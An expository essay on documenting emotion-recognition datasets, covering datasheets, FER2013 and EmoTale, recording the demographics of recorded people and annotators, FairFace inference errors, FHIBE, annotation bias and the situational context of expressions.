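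*A Multimodal Dataset of Student Oral Presentations with Sensors and Evaluation Data* (2026) reports that students could choose which sensors to wear and whether to appear on video, and it states plainly that the data aren't fully anonymous. But the team promises only to "review" withdrawal requests and decide on the appropriate removal "while maintaining the coherence and consistency of the dataset", so a student can't tell whether the team would delete their recording.

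### Preprocessing and labelling

For emotion data, the preprocessing questions cover the labels as well as the usual matters, such as cropping and file formats. The answers should explain who assigned the labels, how many people judged each recording and how the creators combined the judgements. Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the creators kept the raw data, which for an emotion dataset should include each annotator's rating.

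*Chehre* (2026) comes close to an ideal answer. It reports that 1,242 people at one North American university, mostly women and with an average age of 20, rated 2,111 videos of expressions, with about 30 people rating each video. The release includes the ratings. The creators warn that the ratings reflect this group and not the wider population, and call the agreement between raters low, at 0.305 on Krippendorff's alpha.

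Adjectives such as "low" are not much use without the agreement score. Schuhmann and colleagues call an alpha of 0.19 among their expert annotators "moderate", and González-González and colleagues use the same word for 0.41 on Fleiss's kappa, a related measure. Readers also need to know how much of the data the score is based on. One annotator labelled each of the 1,427 videos in BAH, and the team measured agreement on a random sample of only about ten.

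### Uses, distribution and maintenance

Creators should also list tasks the data should not be used for. Hjuler and colleagues warn against training large models on EmoTale, because it is small, and against using it to study spontaneous emotion, because its speakers were acting. Both warnings are sound, but they protect researchers' results, not the people a system might misjudge. *egoEMOTION* identifies behavioural profiling and targeted advertising as possible misuses, and limits access to permanent academic staff who sign an agreement.

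WELD's agreement prohibits using the data to decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, or to train surveillance systems. Yet one of the five tasks Sun proposes for the dataset is predicting which employees will leave (attrition modelling). Making such predictions isn't the same as making employment decisions, and the model scored 0.52 on the more careful of two tests, where 0.5 is chance. But an employer would have little reason to want the predictions except to act on them, so the answer on prohibited uses should explain why the task is included.

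The central question about distribution is whether the terms match what the people recorded agreed to. *GAViD*'s terms prohibit commercial use, surveillance and profiling, which is stricter than the Creative Commons licence on the original videos. The restriction has limited effect because anyone can get the same videos from YouTube under the looser licence.

The maintenance answers should name someone to handle errors and withdrawals after the project ends, and explain how users will hear about changes. For a dataset of people, they should also give any limit on how long the recordings will be kept. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that documentation in public repositories was most complete on uses and motivation, and least complete on collection and processing. This is a problem for emotion data, because the meaning of the labels depends on how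 the data were collected and processed.

### FER2013 and EmoTale

FER2013, a widely used dataset of 35,887 faces from the web, appeared five years before the first draft of the datasheet questions. Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues (2013), in *Challenges in Representation Learning*, describe how Pierre Luc Carrier and Aaron Courville made it. They combined 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", with words for gender, age or ethnicity to make nearly 600 Google searches, and kept the first 1,000 images from each. Software found the faces, and people then rejected images that seemed wrongly labelled, corrected the cropping and removed some duplicates. Two colleagues sorted the emotion words into seven categories and prepared the final greyscale images, each 48 pixels square.

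The table below compares FER2013 with EmoTale, whose creators published a datasheet in 2025, on the central datasheet questions. "Not in the paper" means the creators may know the answer but didn't print it. "Unknowable" means a user can't recover the answer from the data.

| Question | FER2013 | EmoTale |
|---|---|---|
| Why does it exist? | Answered: for a contest between machine-learning methods | Answered: to check speech models on Danish speakers |
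| Who paid? | Partly answered: Google gave the contest prizes, but the paper names no funder for the dataset | Answered: the Novo Nordisk Foundation |
| What do the labels mean? | Partly answered: search words that people checked, without their instructions | Answered: the emotion each speaker had to act, plus annotators' ratings |
| Who labelled it? | Not in the paper | Partly answered: "three independent annotators" |
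| Who are the recorded people? | Partly answered: the search words covered gender, age and ethnicity, but the paper gives no totals | Answered: 12 female and 6 male speakers, aged 9 to 39 |
| How did the expressions come about? | Unknowable: the cropped image doesn't show the occasion | Answered: by acting |
| Could someone identify them? | Not in the paper | Answered: yes, by their voices |
| Did they consent? | Not in the paper | Partly answered: yes, in writing, but without the wording |
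| Can they withdraw? | Not in the paper | Not in the datasheet |
| Which uses are unsuitable? | Not in the paper | Partly answered: technical limits only |
| What is the licence? | Not in the paper | Answered: there is none |

Carrier and Courville collected the FER2013 images from a search engine. None of the steps described in the paper involved contacting the people shown, so those people had no opportunity to consent or refuse. To withdraw now, a person would first have to discover that their face was among the dataset's 35,887 images.

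For someone training a model, the most damaging gap in FER2013's documentation is that Goodfellow and colleagues don't report how many images the human checkers rejected. Each label began as a search word, and people then checked it. AffectNet showed that search words alone make unreliable labels, so FER2013's labels could be quite good if the checkers were strict and very poor if they were lenient.

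They did consider label errors. Goodfellow found that human accuracy on FER2013 was 65%, give or take five points, compared with 68% on photographs of laboratory members acting out the same seven expressions. The team concluded that any label errors didn't make the task much harder for people. They acknowledge that some of the laboratory members may have been bad actors, which weakens the comparison because bad acting in one set and bad labels in the other could produce similar scores. Later users found other problems. *Visual Saliency Maps Can Apply to Facial Expression Recognition* (2018) shows a face with a watermark and two random pictures from the dataset, and *Research on facial expression recognition based on Multimodal data fusion* (2021) reports that it includes cartoon faces.

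EmoTale is much better documented, but its datasheet covers only 28 of the 50 questions. Hjuler and colleagues cover 25 of the 41 general questions but only three of the nine about the people recorded. Some of the missing answers are obvious from the rest, such as whether the team recorded the speakers directly, but whether speakers can withdraw is not. The youngest speaker was nine, and a child whose guardian signed the form might well want the recordings removed a few years later. The datasheet also states that the number of participants won't change. This probably means that the team won't add anyone, but taken literally, it also rules out removing anyone.

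According to the body of the paper, the "three independent annotators" were its first, second and last authors. They worked independently of one another but not of the project, and someone who read only the datasheet would assume they were outsiders. Their involvement doesn't make their ratings wrong. Two of them matched the acted emotion well, with scores of 0.75 and 0.85 on Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement. The paper gives no kappa score for the third, and the datasheet gives none at all.

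### What other formats add

*Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022) presents a Google template that covers 31 aspects of a dataset. Creators must choose a type of annotator from a list that includes experts, employees, contractors, crowdworkers and machines. Other fields cover the number of annotators, their pay, training and instructions, and the percentages who speak each language, live in each place and belong to each gender. The template also separates personal attributes that the creators collected intentionally from those they collected unintentionally, such as an accent in a voice recording that nobody meant to study.

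Pushkarna and colleagues found that readers wanted to know whether missing information was secret or simply unknown. Readers of FER2013's paper can't tell which is true of the items marked "not in the paper" in the table. The gaps are also hard to fill later. Teams told the researchers that people forget how they made older versions of a dataset. A creator who writes "we did not record this" at the time saves later users from searching for an answer that doesn't exist.

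Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. These statements describe the variety of language and the people who spoke and annotated it, and Gebru and colleagues suggest adding their questions to a datasheet where they apply. For example, labelling EmoTale's 350 English recordings only as "English" would leave out that the speakers were recruited around Copenhagen. A model might do badly on these recordings because of Danish accents rather than the emotions expressed.

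In *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024) offer a short checklist for videos of facial emotion. Creators should report whether the recorded people followed a script or responded to an incentive, how the team chose the annotators, and whether the annotators judged single frames or longer segments, with or without sound. A general datasheet has no question about sound, but the answer can change what a label means. BAH's annotators could hear what people said. When González-González and colleagues tested models on one kind of input at a time, the models scored 0.550 with the transcript, 0.517 with faces and 0.466 with the voice, compared with 0.446 for always answering "no". Part of what the annotators labelled was probably in the words, so a model given only faces can't learn it.

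Egele and colleagues also separate public documentation for users from private documentation for auditors. This is sensible, because some companies consider their methods confidential and some laws restrict publishing attributes such as race. But it leaves users dependent on auditors whose findings they may never see.

All of these formats describe a dataset that someone has made or decided to make. Mohammad's ethics sheet describes the task of emotion recognition itself and is meant to make people think before they build anything. It has 50 considerations in five groups: the design of the task, the data, the method, the evaluation, and the effects on privacy and social groups. In one, Mohammad asks developers to choose between studying individuals and studying trends across large groups, where errors about any one person matter less. In another, Mohammad asks them to consider people who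 express emotions in less common ways, including some autistic people, and to report how many annotators are neurodivergent, if the annotators are comfortable sharing that.

Mohammad doesn't take a position on whether anyone should build these systems, and hopes others will write competing sheets, since a single authoritative one would hide disagreement. But Mohammad is firm that no machine can determine a person's true emotional state, and that developers shouldn't claim otherwise. The sheet also includes questions about who benefits from automating a task and whether doing so gives more power to those who already have it. A datasheet for WELD can record that security cameras supplied the faces and that staff signed a form every year, but Mohammad's questions would have come up before anyone connected the cameras to emotion-recognition software.

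## Recording who the people and the annotators are

EmoTale's datasheet gives the ages of its 18 speakers only as a range, 9 to 39. Someone building a reading tutor for primary schools would want to know how many of the speakers are children, but with that range there could be anywhere from one to 17. Gebru and colleagues ask dataset creators which groups a dataset identifies and how large they are, but let them choose the attributes and categories. For emotion data, the most useful attributes are those that could change how a person shows an emotion or how someone else reads it.

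### Age

A datasheet should state how many people fall into each age band, not only the overall range. 4DFAB, a dataset of three-dimensional faces, covers ages 5 to 75, but *Towards affective computing that works for everyone* (Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga, 2023) reports that the very young made up only 2.8% of its 180 participants, or about five people. Developers can see this shortage because 4DFAB's creators published percentages for each age group.

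Many dataset creators report only an age range. In their survey of emotion datasets, *Representational bias in expression and annotation of emotions in audiovisual databases*, Saakyan, Hakobyan and Drimalla (2021) had to count a range of 19 to 48 as covering three age groups, including 12 to 19, even if the dataset had only one teenager. A mean doesn't show the distribution either, since a mean age of 30 could come from a group who are all 30 or from equal numbers of people aged 20 and 40. If some people contributed more recordings than others, the datasheet should give the number of recordings in each age band as well as the number of people, because a model learns from recordings.

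Age may affect both how a face shows emotion and how an observer reads it. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga report that older faces have less muscle tone, more wrinkles and smaller eyebrow movements, which could hide surprise or anger from software. They also report that children's expressions may be less distinct than adults'. Saakyan and colleagues cite research suggesting that older observers are less sensitive to negative emotions.

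### Sex and gender

Sex refers to bodily characteristics, and gender to identity and social role. Sex is likely to matter most for voices and physiological signals, while gender may shape how people learn to express themselves. Creators should report the two separately, or state which one they asked about, because a column headed "M/F" could contain either, or an experimenter's guess.

A model's predictions may differ between women and men because of features that tend to accompany gender, such as beards and make-up. Chen and Joo's *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition* describes an experiment by Emily Denton and colleagues on a smile classifier trained on CelebA. The classifier was more likely to predict "smiling" after the team digitally removed a person's beard or added lipstick, with everything else unchanged. Some studies have found that women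 and men differ on average in how strongly they express emotion, so a developer who had recorded only gender might attribute the difference in predictions to how women and men smile. Recording beards and make-up as well would help to test that explanation.

### Ethnicity, language and country

Ethnic categories are hard to interpret without their source. A woman with Iraqi parents would probably choose "Western Asia", a part of Asia, in Sony's FHIBE dataset. In the categories of FairFace, a widely used face classifier, she would be Middle Eastern. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (Wei, Gulati and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI-generated faces, would put her under "Others". The share of Asian people is therefore not comparable across the three. A datasheet should reproduce the question and the options, name the source of the categories, and state whether people could choose more than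 one.

Creators often use ethnicity as a proxy for things they could record directly. Skin tone affects how a camera captures a face, while country and language are better clues than ethnicity to which expressions a person learned to use and when to hide them. Annotators react to the ethnicity they think they see. Skin tone is a poor substitute for ethnicity because it changes with lighting, and *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) found that it doesn't separate East Asian faces from White ones.

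Creators should report the language people spoke in the recording, their first language, any regional accent and whether anyone was signing. In American Sign Language, raised eyebrows can mark a yes-or-no question, and an annotator who doesn't sign might label them as surprise. Creators should be equally precise about country, since a person's nationality, country of residence and family background may all differ.

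### Health and disability

People with depression or schizophrenia may show little emotion on their faces while still feeling it. Parkinson's disease can make speech monotone, and post-traumatic stress disorder can exaggerate or blunt emotional responses. An annotator could read such a person's expression correctly and label them "neutral" even though they are feeling an emotion.

Dataset creators should report who they excluded as well as who took part. Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga found three datasets of physiological signals whose creators described participants simply as "healthy". WESAD, a dataset from wearable sensors, has a more specific description, which excludes people with "pregnancy, heavy smoking, mental disorders, chronic and cardiovascular diseases". SEED's creators had noticed that their technology worked less well on introverted people and people with unstable moods, so they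 used a personality questionnaire to exclude them from this dataset of brain signals. A model tested only on SEED would probably look more accurate than it would be in ordinary use, and a buyer could find out why only if the documentation stated this exclusion.

### How strong the evidence is

Verhoef and Fosch-Villaronga list useful attributes to consider, but some of the studies they cite are about other subjects. Their source for the effects of ageing on software is a study of virtual humans. They cite studies of face recognition, which identifies people, for lower accuracy on women's faces and for cultural differences in expression. Their source for the difficulty that neurodivergent people may have in expressing emotion is a review of emotion recognition in child psychiatry.

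The evidence on flattened expression and the psychological research on age that Saakyan and colleagues cite are more direct. But these are average differences between groups, and they don't show which way a particular model will err or by how much. They justify recording the attributes and testing the model on each group, but they wouldn't justify adjusting predictions because someone is old or female.

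### Self-reported, perceived and inferred attributes

A self-reported attribute comes from the person it describes, a perceived one from an observer, and an inferred one from a classifier. A datasheet should identify each attribute as self-reported, perceived or inferred, because the three kinds measure different things.

Self-report is the best evidence of who took part, and the only practical way to learn about gender identity, first language or a disability that doesn't show. It can still be wrong, and FHIBE acknowledges that it accepted participants' ages and pronouns without checking them. Perceived attributes are more useful for studying annotators, who see a person's face but not their questionnaire answers. If annotators label people they take to be women as happier, self-reported gender will measure the effect less directly than perceived gender would.

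Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, make a similar argument for using inferred attributes. A facial-expression model has no access to anyone's true age or ethnicity, so it can discriminate only by appearance, and a classifier that infers these attributes from appearance can reveal that discrimination. The argument works for differences in appearance but not for differences in how people from different places express themselves, because two people who look alike may have grown up in different cultures.

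Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, object to guessing race and gender from images at all. They argue that doing so can entrench stereotypes, hurt people who are misclassified and undermine results that depend on the guesses.

### Filling gaps with FairFace

For web-collected datasets, some researchers use FairFace to infer the missing attributes. FairFace is both a dataset of 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, and a classifier trained on it. Kärkkäinen and Joo started from the racial categories of the US Census, treated Latino as a race, and separated groups such as Middle Eastern and Southeast Asian. They dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found very few examples of either.

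For FairFace, three crowdworkers judged each face, and the team used any answer that at least two of them gave as the label. If all three differed, three more people judged the face, and the team discarded it if they couldn't agree either. FairFace therefore predicts what crowdworkers would say about a face, and its training data excludes the faces they disagreed about most.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used the FairFace classifier to compare 20 facial-expression datasets. Their software found and cropped each face, and the classifier assigned it one of two genders, one of nine age bands and one of seven racial groups. The team could then count, for example, how many of the happy faces FairFace classed as female.

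The quality of such a table varies by attribute. Kärkkäinen and Joo tested the classifier on photographs from tweets, news outlets and protests. On average it matched crowdworkers' judgements of gender 95.7% of the time, but their judgements of age only 53.6% of the time. On race it scored 81.5% overall, with large differences between groups:

| Group, according to crowdworkers | Faces that FairFace put in the same group |
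|---|---|
| White | 92.8% |
| Black | 81.5% |
| East Asian | 76.4% |
| Middle Eastern | 74.2% |
| Indian | 61.1% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.6% |
| Latino | 24.7% |

The overall score looks good because most of the faces were White. Suppose a datasheet uses FairFace to describe 10,000 faces, of which crowdworkers would class 1,000 as Latino. FairFace would class about 247 of those 1,000 as Latino. If it also wrongly classed 2% of the other 9,000 as Latino (an invented figure), the datasheet would report about 427 Latino faces, or 4.3% instead of 10%.

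A creator who knows the error rates can correct the total. If $p$ is the true share, $q$ the share FairFace reports, $r$ the proportion of the group it finds and $f$ the proportion of everyone else it wrongly adds, then

$$q = rp + f(1-p) \qquad \text{and so} \qquad p = \frac{q-f}{r-f}$$

But $r$ changes from one source of photographs to another. For Latino faces, it was 30.5% on the tweets and 16.9% on the protest photographs. The corrected share in this example would be 8% with the tweet figure and 15% with the protest figure. Creators therefore need to measure the error rates on a hand-labelled sample of their own dataset.

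A better classifier might not help much. FairFace identified race correctly for 90% of the portraits in the Chicago Face Database, a laboratory dataset, but it was so much less accurate on Latino and Indian faces that Wei and colleagues merged these groups with Middle Eastern faces into "Others". They then asked 19 people to identify race from faces. The raters were right about White, Black and Asian faces 89% to 97% of the time, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Merging these groups makes the figures more reliable, but the table no longer shows results for each of them.

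Before FairFace classifies anyone, its face detector can pick up people in the background, as *Fairness is in the details* (2025) shows, so a table may count bystanders. The detector can also miss faces, and may miss more for some emotions than for others. In Wei and colleagues' study, it failed most often on images of fear, because the image generators often drew people with their hands over their faces. A similar problem in a dataset of real people would leave some of the most frightened people out of the table. Creators who use FairFace should therefore report how many images had no detected face for each emotion, and should also mark every attribute as inferred.

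### FHIBE and self-reported data

FHIBE, published by Sony AI in 2025, shows what creators can record when they ask people directly. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries or areas. Everyone photographed gave written consent, and the median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage.

The supplement to *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* lists every answer option. For ancestry, people had to choose at least one of five world regions and could add a subregion. For pronouns, the options were four sets of pronouns, "none of the above" and "prefer not to say". They matched their skin to one of six colours twice, once for their natural skin tone and once for how it looked in the photograph. The disability question was optional and listed six kinds of difficulty, such as hearing, vision and walking.

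Recording who was excluded is just as informative. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) states that participants had to be adults and pass a short English test, and couldn't live in mainland China or four American states. Readers can therefore tell that the participants, who come from 81 countries or areas, all understood English. The datasheet also notes that older people are underrepresented.

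Such work is expensive. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, not counting the 25 staff. But much of that probably went on worldwide recruitment and detailed image annotation. A laboratory that already has 40 participants in the room can add a page of questions for very little money.

FHIBE's terms prohibit developers from using it to test emotion-recognition systems. It also has no emotion labels, so it is useful for emotion datasets only as an example of documentation.

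### The annotators

Documentation needs to describe the annotators as carefully as the people recorded. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) is a separate document about FHIBE's annotators. It covers their recruitment, training, pay and demographics, and the checks on their work.

The first thing to report is how many people judged each recording. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a certain face fearful and 40% would call it surprised. A single annotator would label it fearful 60% of the time, a majority vote of three would do so 65% of the time, and a majority vote of eleven 75%. More annotators make the label more stable, but they don't correct an error that most of them share.

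Chen and Joo looked for one such shared error. They asked whether annotators label men and women differently when their faces make the same movements. If the labels are unbiased, then

$$P(\text{happy}\mid \text{AU6}, \text{AU12}, \text{woman}) = P(\text{happy}\mid \text{AU6}, \text{AU12}, \text{man})$$

where AU6 and AU12 are the action units for raised cheeks and raised lip corners. They used software to detect both. Among faces that showed both movements, the proportions labelled "happy" were:

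| Dataset | Source | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet, labelled by people | Web | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| ExpW | Web | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| RAF-DB | Web | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| Chicago Face Database | Laboratory | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| KDEF | Laboratory | 83.8% | 77.1% |

In all three web datasets, annotators labelled smiling women as happy more often than smiling men. The pattern was reversed for anger. The gap is larger in RAF-DB than in AffectNet, even though RAF-DB had about 40 annotators per image and AffectNet mostly had one, as one would expect if the annotators shared a stereotype.

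A model trained on ExpW also showed the bias. It classed 39.2% of women and 33.4% of men as happy in a test set where the true proportions of happy women and happy men were equal. When Chen and Joo changed some training labels to remove the bias, the figures became 36.6% and 36.0%.

The finding has weaknesses, since the software detects action units imperfectly and two smiles with the same action units may differ in other ways. In AffectNet and ExpW, a classifier assigned the gender labels, and if it tended to label smiling faces as female, it would have exaggerated the gap. But the gap also appears in RAF-DB, which has its own gender annotations.

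The contrast with laboratory datasets is less certain. Chen and Joo suggest that experts check laboratory images more carefully, but the label in a laboratory dataset is often the expression a person was asked to pose, which leaves less room for an annotator's stereotype. The laboratory samples are also small. Among faces in the Chicago Face Database with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, 38.3% of men and 48.7% of women were labeled "happy". That gap is about as large as the one in ExpW for the same movements, but there were too few faces to rule out chance.

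Chen and Joo found that annotators also labelled younger people as happy more often, and found no evidence of a systematic difference by race. They recommend further work on age and race, because most of the people in these datasets are young and White.

They also did not test whether different groups of annotators gave different labels, though other evidence suggests the labels might differ. People tend to recognise emotions more accurately in members of their own ethnic or cultural group, which psychologists call an own-group advantage. Saakyan and colleagues cite two studies for this, including a 2002 meta-analysis by Elfenbein and Ambady. They also cite evidence that women may recognise emotions better than men in some circumstances, and a study that complicates this finding.

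If annotators have an own-group advantage, they label emotions more accurately in people from their own group. Thirty Danish annotators might then label Danish faces well and Korean faces poorly, so a datasheet should describe the annotators and the people recorded with the same categories. FHIBE goes further by attaching an anonymous annotator number to each annotation, with the annotator's age band, pronouns and ancestry if they disclosed them. If emotion labels were recorded this way, researchers could test directly for an own-group advantage.

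Demographics won't explain every disagreement between annotators. *Subjectivity in Emotional Perception* (Rokoma, 2026), a bachelor's thesis reviewing 30 experiments, found that people who have trouble identifying their own feelings tend to be worse at recognising other people's, and that observers sometimes project their own mood onto a face. The evidence on empathy and personality was mixed. The benefit of giving annotators personality tests is too uncertain to justify the intrusion, and using several annotators per recording reduces the effect of any one person's mood.

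Creators can also compare agreement between groups of annotators. FHIBE's team sent the same 70 images to every company that supplied annotators, and each company annotated them three times, which let the team compare agreement within and between companies. For emotion labels, the same design could show whether one company's staff had learned a labelling habit that others didn't share.

Annotators may answer "What is this person feeling?" and "What does this face express?" differently, so the wording of their instructions matters. FHIBE's annotators had slides, training videos and example images. The crowdwork sheet calls for the precise instructions, but Hutiri and Hoag's answer only lists the tasks the guidelines covered. An emotion datasheet should include the full text of the instructions.

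Creators should also report annotators' hourly pay, counting time spent in training. FHIBE's annotators received at least the minimum wage where they lived. Pay is mainly a question of fairness, but it may also affect label quality, since annotators paid per face have a reason to hurry.

### Objections to collecting personal attributes

Recording who people are can compromise their privacy. Anyone who recognises a face in FHIBE can look up that person's age, nationality, ancestry and pronouns. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that they can't guarantee anonymity, and that revealing someone's pronouns could expose that person to discrimination in some places.

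Small groups make participants easier to identify. Xiang and colleagues divide FHIBE into 1,234 groups by age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The median group has nine images, and some have only one. Since participants contributed about six photographs each, many groups probably contain just one or two people. In a dataset without faces, such as heart-rate recordings, a rare combination of attributes may be enough to identify a participant.

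Creators can reduce these risks by making questions optional, publishing age bands instead of exact ages, and giving access only to people who sign an agreement. They can also release sensitive attributes only as totals, as FHIBE does for disability, pregnancy, height and weight.

Publishing only totals protects individuals, but developers can't use totals to find out whether a model works worse for disabled people. The dataset's creators could offer to run that test and publish the result. Withholding individual answers also doesn't always keep them private. FHIBE doesn't publish each person's country of residence, but a reader could often guess it from the person's nationality and the country where each photograph was taken, which FHIBE does publish. And if a team updates its totals after one person withdraws, anyone with both versions can subtract one from the other and learn that person's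 answers. Updating the totals only after several withdrawals would make this harder.

Agreements deter misuse but can't prevent it. Optional questions let people withhold information, but they leave gaps in the data, and those who decline may differ from those who answer. A datasheet should therefore report how many people declined each question. FHIBE's crowdworkers had to provide demographic information to work as annotators, while the supplying companies' employees could decline. The requirement probably made the data more complete, but it gave the crowdworkers less choice.

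Another objection is that printing racial categories in a table makes them look like facts of nature. In FairFace, for example, Kärkkäinen and Joo justify treating Latino as a race by saying that it "can be judged from the facial appearance", yet their classifier labelled as Latino only a quarter of the faces that crowdworkers had judged to be Latino. Wei and colleagues reply that they use their categories for measurement and do not claim that these are natural human types. FHIBE's team avoided the problem in part by asking people about their ancestry and never asking annotators to judge race.

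The objection is strong when an observer or a classifier assigns the categories, but weaker when people describe themselves and the datasheet explains where the categories came from. Leaving the attributes out would also prevent anyone from checking whether a system fails the groups that the categories describe.

### An example

The table below documents an invented dataset of 1,200 video clips in which 120 people in England talk about their week. The creators merged any group with fewer than five people. They share individual answers only with researchers who sign an agreement.

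| | Recorded people (120) | Annotators (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of attributes | Self-reported on the day of recording | Self-reported when hired |
| Age | 18–29: 48; 30–44: 34; 45–59: 23; 60 and over: 15 | 18–29: 14; 30–44: 10; 45 and over: 6 |
| Gender | Women 62; men 53; another gender or no answer 5 | Women 17; men 13 |
| Sex | Not asked | Not asked |
| Ethnicity (main groups in the 2021 census of England and Wales) | White 71; Asian 26; Black 12; mixed, other or no answer 11 | White 19; Asian 6; all other groups or no answer 5 |
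| Skin tone (own choice from six colours) | Two lightest 58; two middle 41; two darkest 21 | Not asked |
| Language | All spoke English; first language English 93, another language 27 | All fluent in English; first language English 24, another language 6 |
| Disability or condition affecting face, voice or hearing (optional) | Yes 9; no 97; no answer 14 | Not asked |
| Exclusions | Under-18s; nobody for health reasons | 4 of 34 applicants, who failed a practice round |
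| Pay | £30 each | £15 an hour, including training |
| Instructions | Full text in an appendix | Full text in an appendix; question: "What emotion does this person seem to feel?" |
| Judgements | Did not rate themselves | 6 per clip; 240 clips per annotator |
| Agreement | Not applicable | Krippendorff's alpha 0.38 on all 1,200 clips |

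## Recording the situation in which emotion was expressed and judged

*AffectReveal* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much knowing the situation affects how people judge emotion. Six annotators judged the emotion in 480 images and short silent clips from news, interviews and television series. They matched the dataset's label 34% of the time from the images and clips alone, and 72% of the time when they also had a description of the event, such as a headline or the surrounding dialogue. In the paper's main example, an athlete in tears looks sad until the viewer learns that the athlete has just won an Olympic final.

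The gap would probably be smaller for ordinary recordings. The team kept only images and clips that it considered insufficient or misleading on their own, and the people who assigned the labels had also read about the event. But the experiment shows that the same pictures can receive very different labels. A datasheet therefore has to describe the situation and how much of it the annotators knew.

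### The lens model

Psychologists use the lens model to describe how people express emotion and how others perceive it. *Context in Human Emotion Perception for Automatic Affect Detection* (Dudzik, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) uses a version with three steps. In expression, a person's emotion affects something measurable, such as the pitch of the voice. In transmission, that signal travels to an observer, through the air or, in a dataset, through a microphone and a compressed file. In perception, the observer treats the signal as a set of cues and infers an emotion from them.

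An annotator might label a phone call "fear" because the caller's voice shook with fright, because a bad line made the voice sound shaky, or because the annotator knew the call went to an ambulance service and heard fear in an ordinary voice. A reader can judge which explanation is likely only if the datasheet describes how the emotion was expressed, transmitted and perceived.

In *Salience Adjustment for Context-Based Emotion Recognition*, Han and Gratch (2025) studied how people judge emotion, using 100 seven-second videos of players learning the result of a game for lottery tickets. Each player could offer to split the pot or try to steal it. Some annotators saw only the video, some read only a description of the game and its outcome, and some had both. Among the third of videos with the most expressive faces, 82% of the judgements based on both were closer to the video-only judgements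 than to the description-only ones. Among the least expressive third, the face and the situation had about equal influence.

One theory of how people combine the two is Bayesian cue integration:

$$P(e\mid f,c) \propto \frac{P(e\mid f)\,P(e\mid c)}{P(e)}$$

where $e$ is an emotion, $f$ is the face and $c$ is the situation. In an invented example, a player smiles after a partner steals the pot. From the face alone, annotators would choose joy 70% of the time and anger 30%. From the outcome alone, they would choose joy 10% of the time and anger 90%. If joy and anger are equally common overall, the formula gives 21% for joy and 79% for anger.

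Han and Gratch adjust the formula by raising $P(e\mid f)$ to the power $w$ and $P(e\mid c)$ to the power $1-w$, with a larger $w$ for more expressive faces. If the smile is broad and $w$ is 0.9, joy rises to 63%. Their version had a correlation of 0.87 with annotators' judgements of valence, compared with 0.74 for the original. They tested it on only one game, in which people smiled a lot, so the weights may not suit other situations.

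*VIBE* (2025), which tests vision-language models on social situations, cites a 2011 experiment in which people interpreted the same facial expression differently when the body's posture changed.

### The recorded person's situation

Elicitation is how an expression came about. *SEWA DB* (2019), which presents a database of audio and video recordings, distinguishes three kinds of behaviour. In posed behaviour, a person portrays an emotion on request. Induced behaviour is a response to something researchers set up, such as a film clip or a rigged computer system. Spontaneous behaviour comes from natural interaction between people, or between a person and a machine.

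A datasheet needs more detail than a label such as "posed" or "induced". A film actor and a student told to look disgusted are both posing, but the actor has a plot and a partner to react to. For posed recordings, creators should quote the exact request, because "smile" and "think of a time you were happy" may produce different faces. For induced recordings, they should identify the stimulus, its length and its place in the session, and disclose any deception. In *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused*, Hong, Kulić and Tian (2026) programmed a delivery robot to stop too far from people packing bags of sweets, to surprise or frustrate them. The trick alone wouldn't justify labelling those people "frustrated", since some may have found it funny.

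The task matters because concentration can look like displeasure. Hong and colleagues also tested software on 36 videos of people making a bird feeder while a robot handed them materials. Observers often described these people with neutral or positive words such as "focused". A conventional system classified each person's face and listed nearby objects. Its outputs were on average 0.43 points more negative than the observers' descriptions, on a sentiment scale from −1 to 1. The team concluded that the system often misread people, but wording may explain part of the gap, because an output such as "neutral person, scissors, chair" contains no positive words.

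The same study gives weaker evidence that seeing the whole scene solves the problem. Two versions of Gemini 2.5, a vision-language model, produced descriptions closer in meaning to the observers', but their descriptions were 0.46 and 0.58 too positive on the sentiment scale. When the team made one version choose a single emotion word, its advantage over the face classifier was too small to rule out chance.

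Creators should name the type of place, such as a classroom or a hospital ward, and describe its lighting and noise. Buyers can then compare it with the place where they plan to use the system. EU law also addresses this comparison for some systems. An exact address is rarely necessary and could identify people.

The datasheet should also state how many other people were present, how they were related to the recorded person, and who could see or hear whom. An employee may smile at a manager's joke but not at the same joke from a friend. A researcher watching through a camera also counts as an observer if the recorded person knew the researcher was watching.

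The language and culture of an interaction can differ from those of the people in it. Two Koreans working in London may speak English in a meeting and Korean at lunch, and may show anger differently in each, but a column for first language would not record the difference.

Recording equipment affects how much of an expression is captured. Among the datasets that Schneider and colleagues surveyed, MAHNOB-HCI's cameras recorded 60 frames a second and FRUST's recorded 20. An expression lasting a quarter of a second would fill 15 frames in MAHNOB-HCI but only five in FRUST. For physiological signals, dataset creators should report where they placed the sensors and whether people were moving, because physical activity, as well as emotion, changes heart rate. Sensors can also affect the expression itself, since electrodes on the face are likely to keep people aware that they are in an experiment.

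The recording date can help later users understand oddities in the data, such as the masks many people wore in public in 2020. The month and year are usually enough, and an exact date could make a person easier to identify.

If people rated their own emotions, the datasheet should give the delay between the event and the rating, because memory can distort self-reports. It should also state whether they watched the recording first, as K-EmoCon's participants did.

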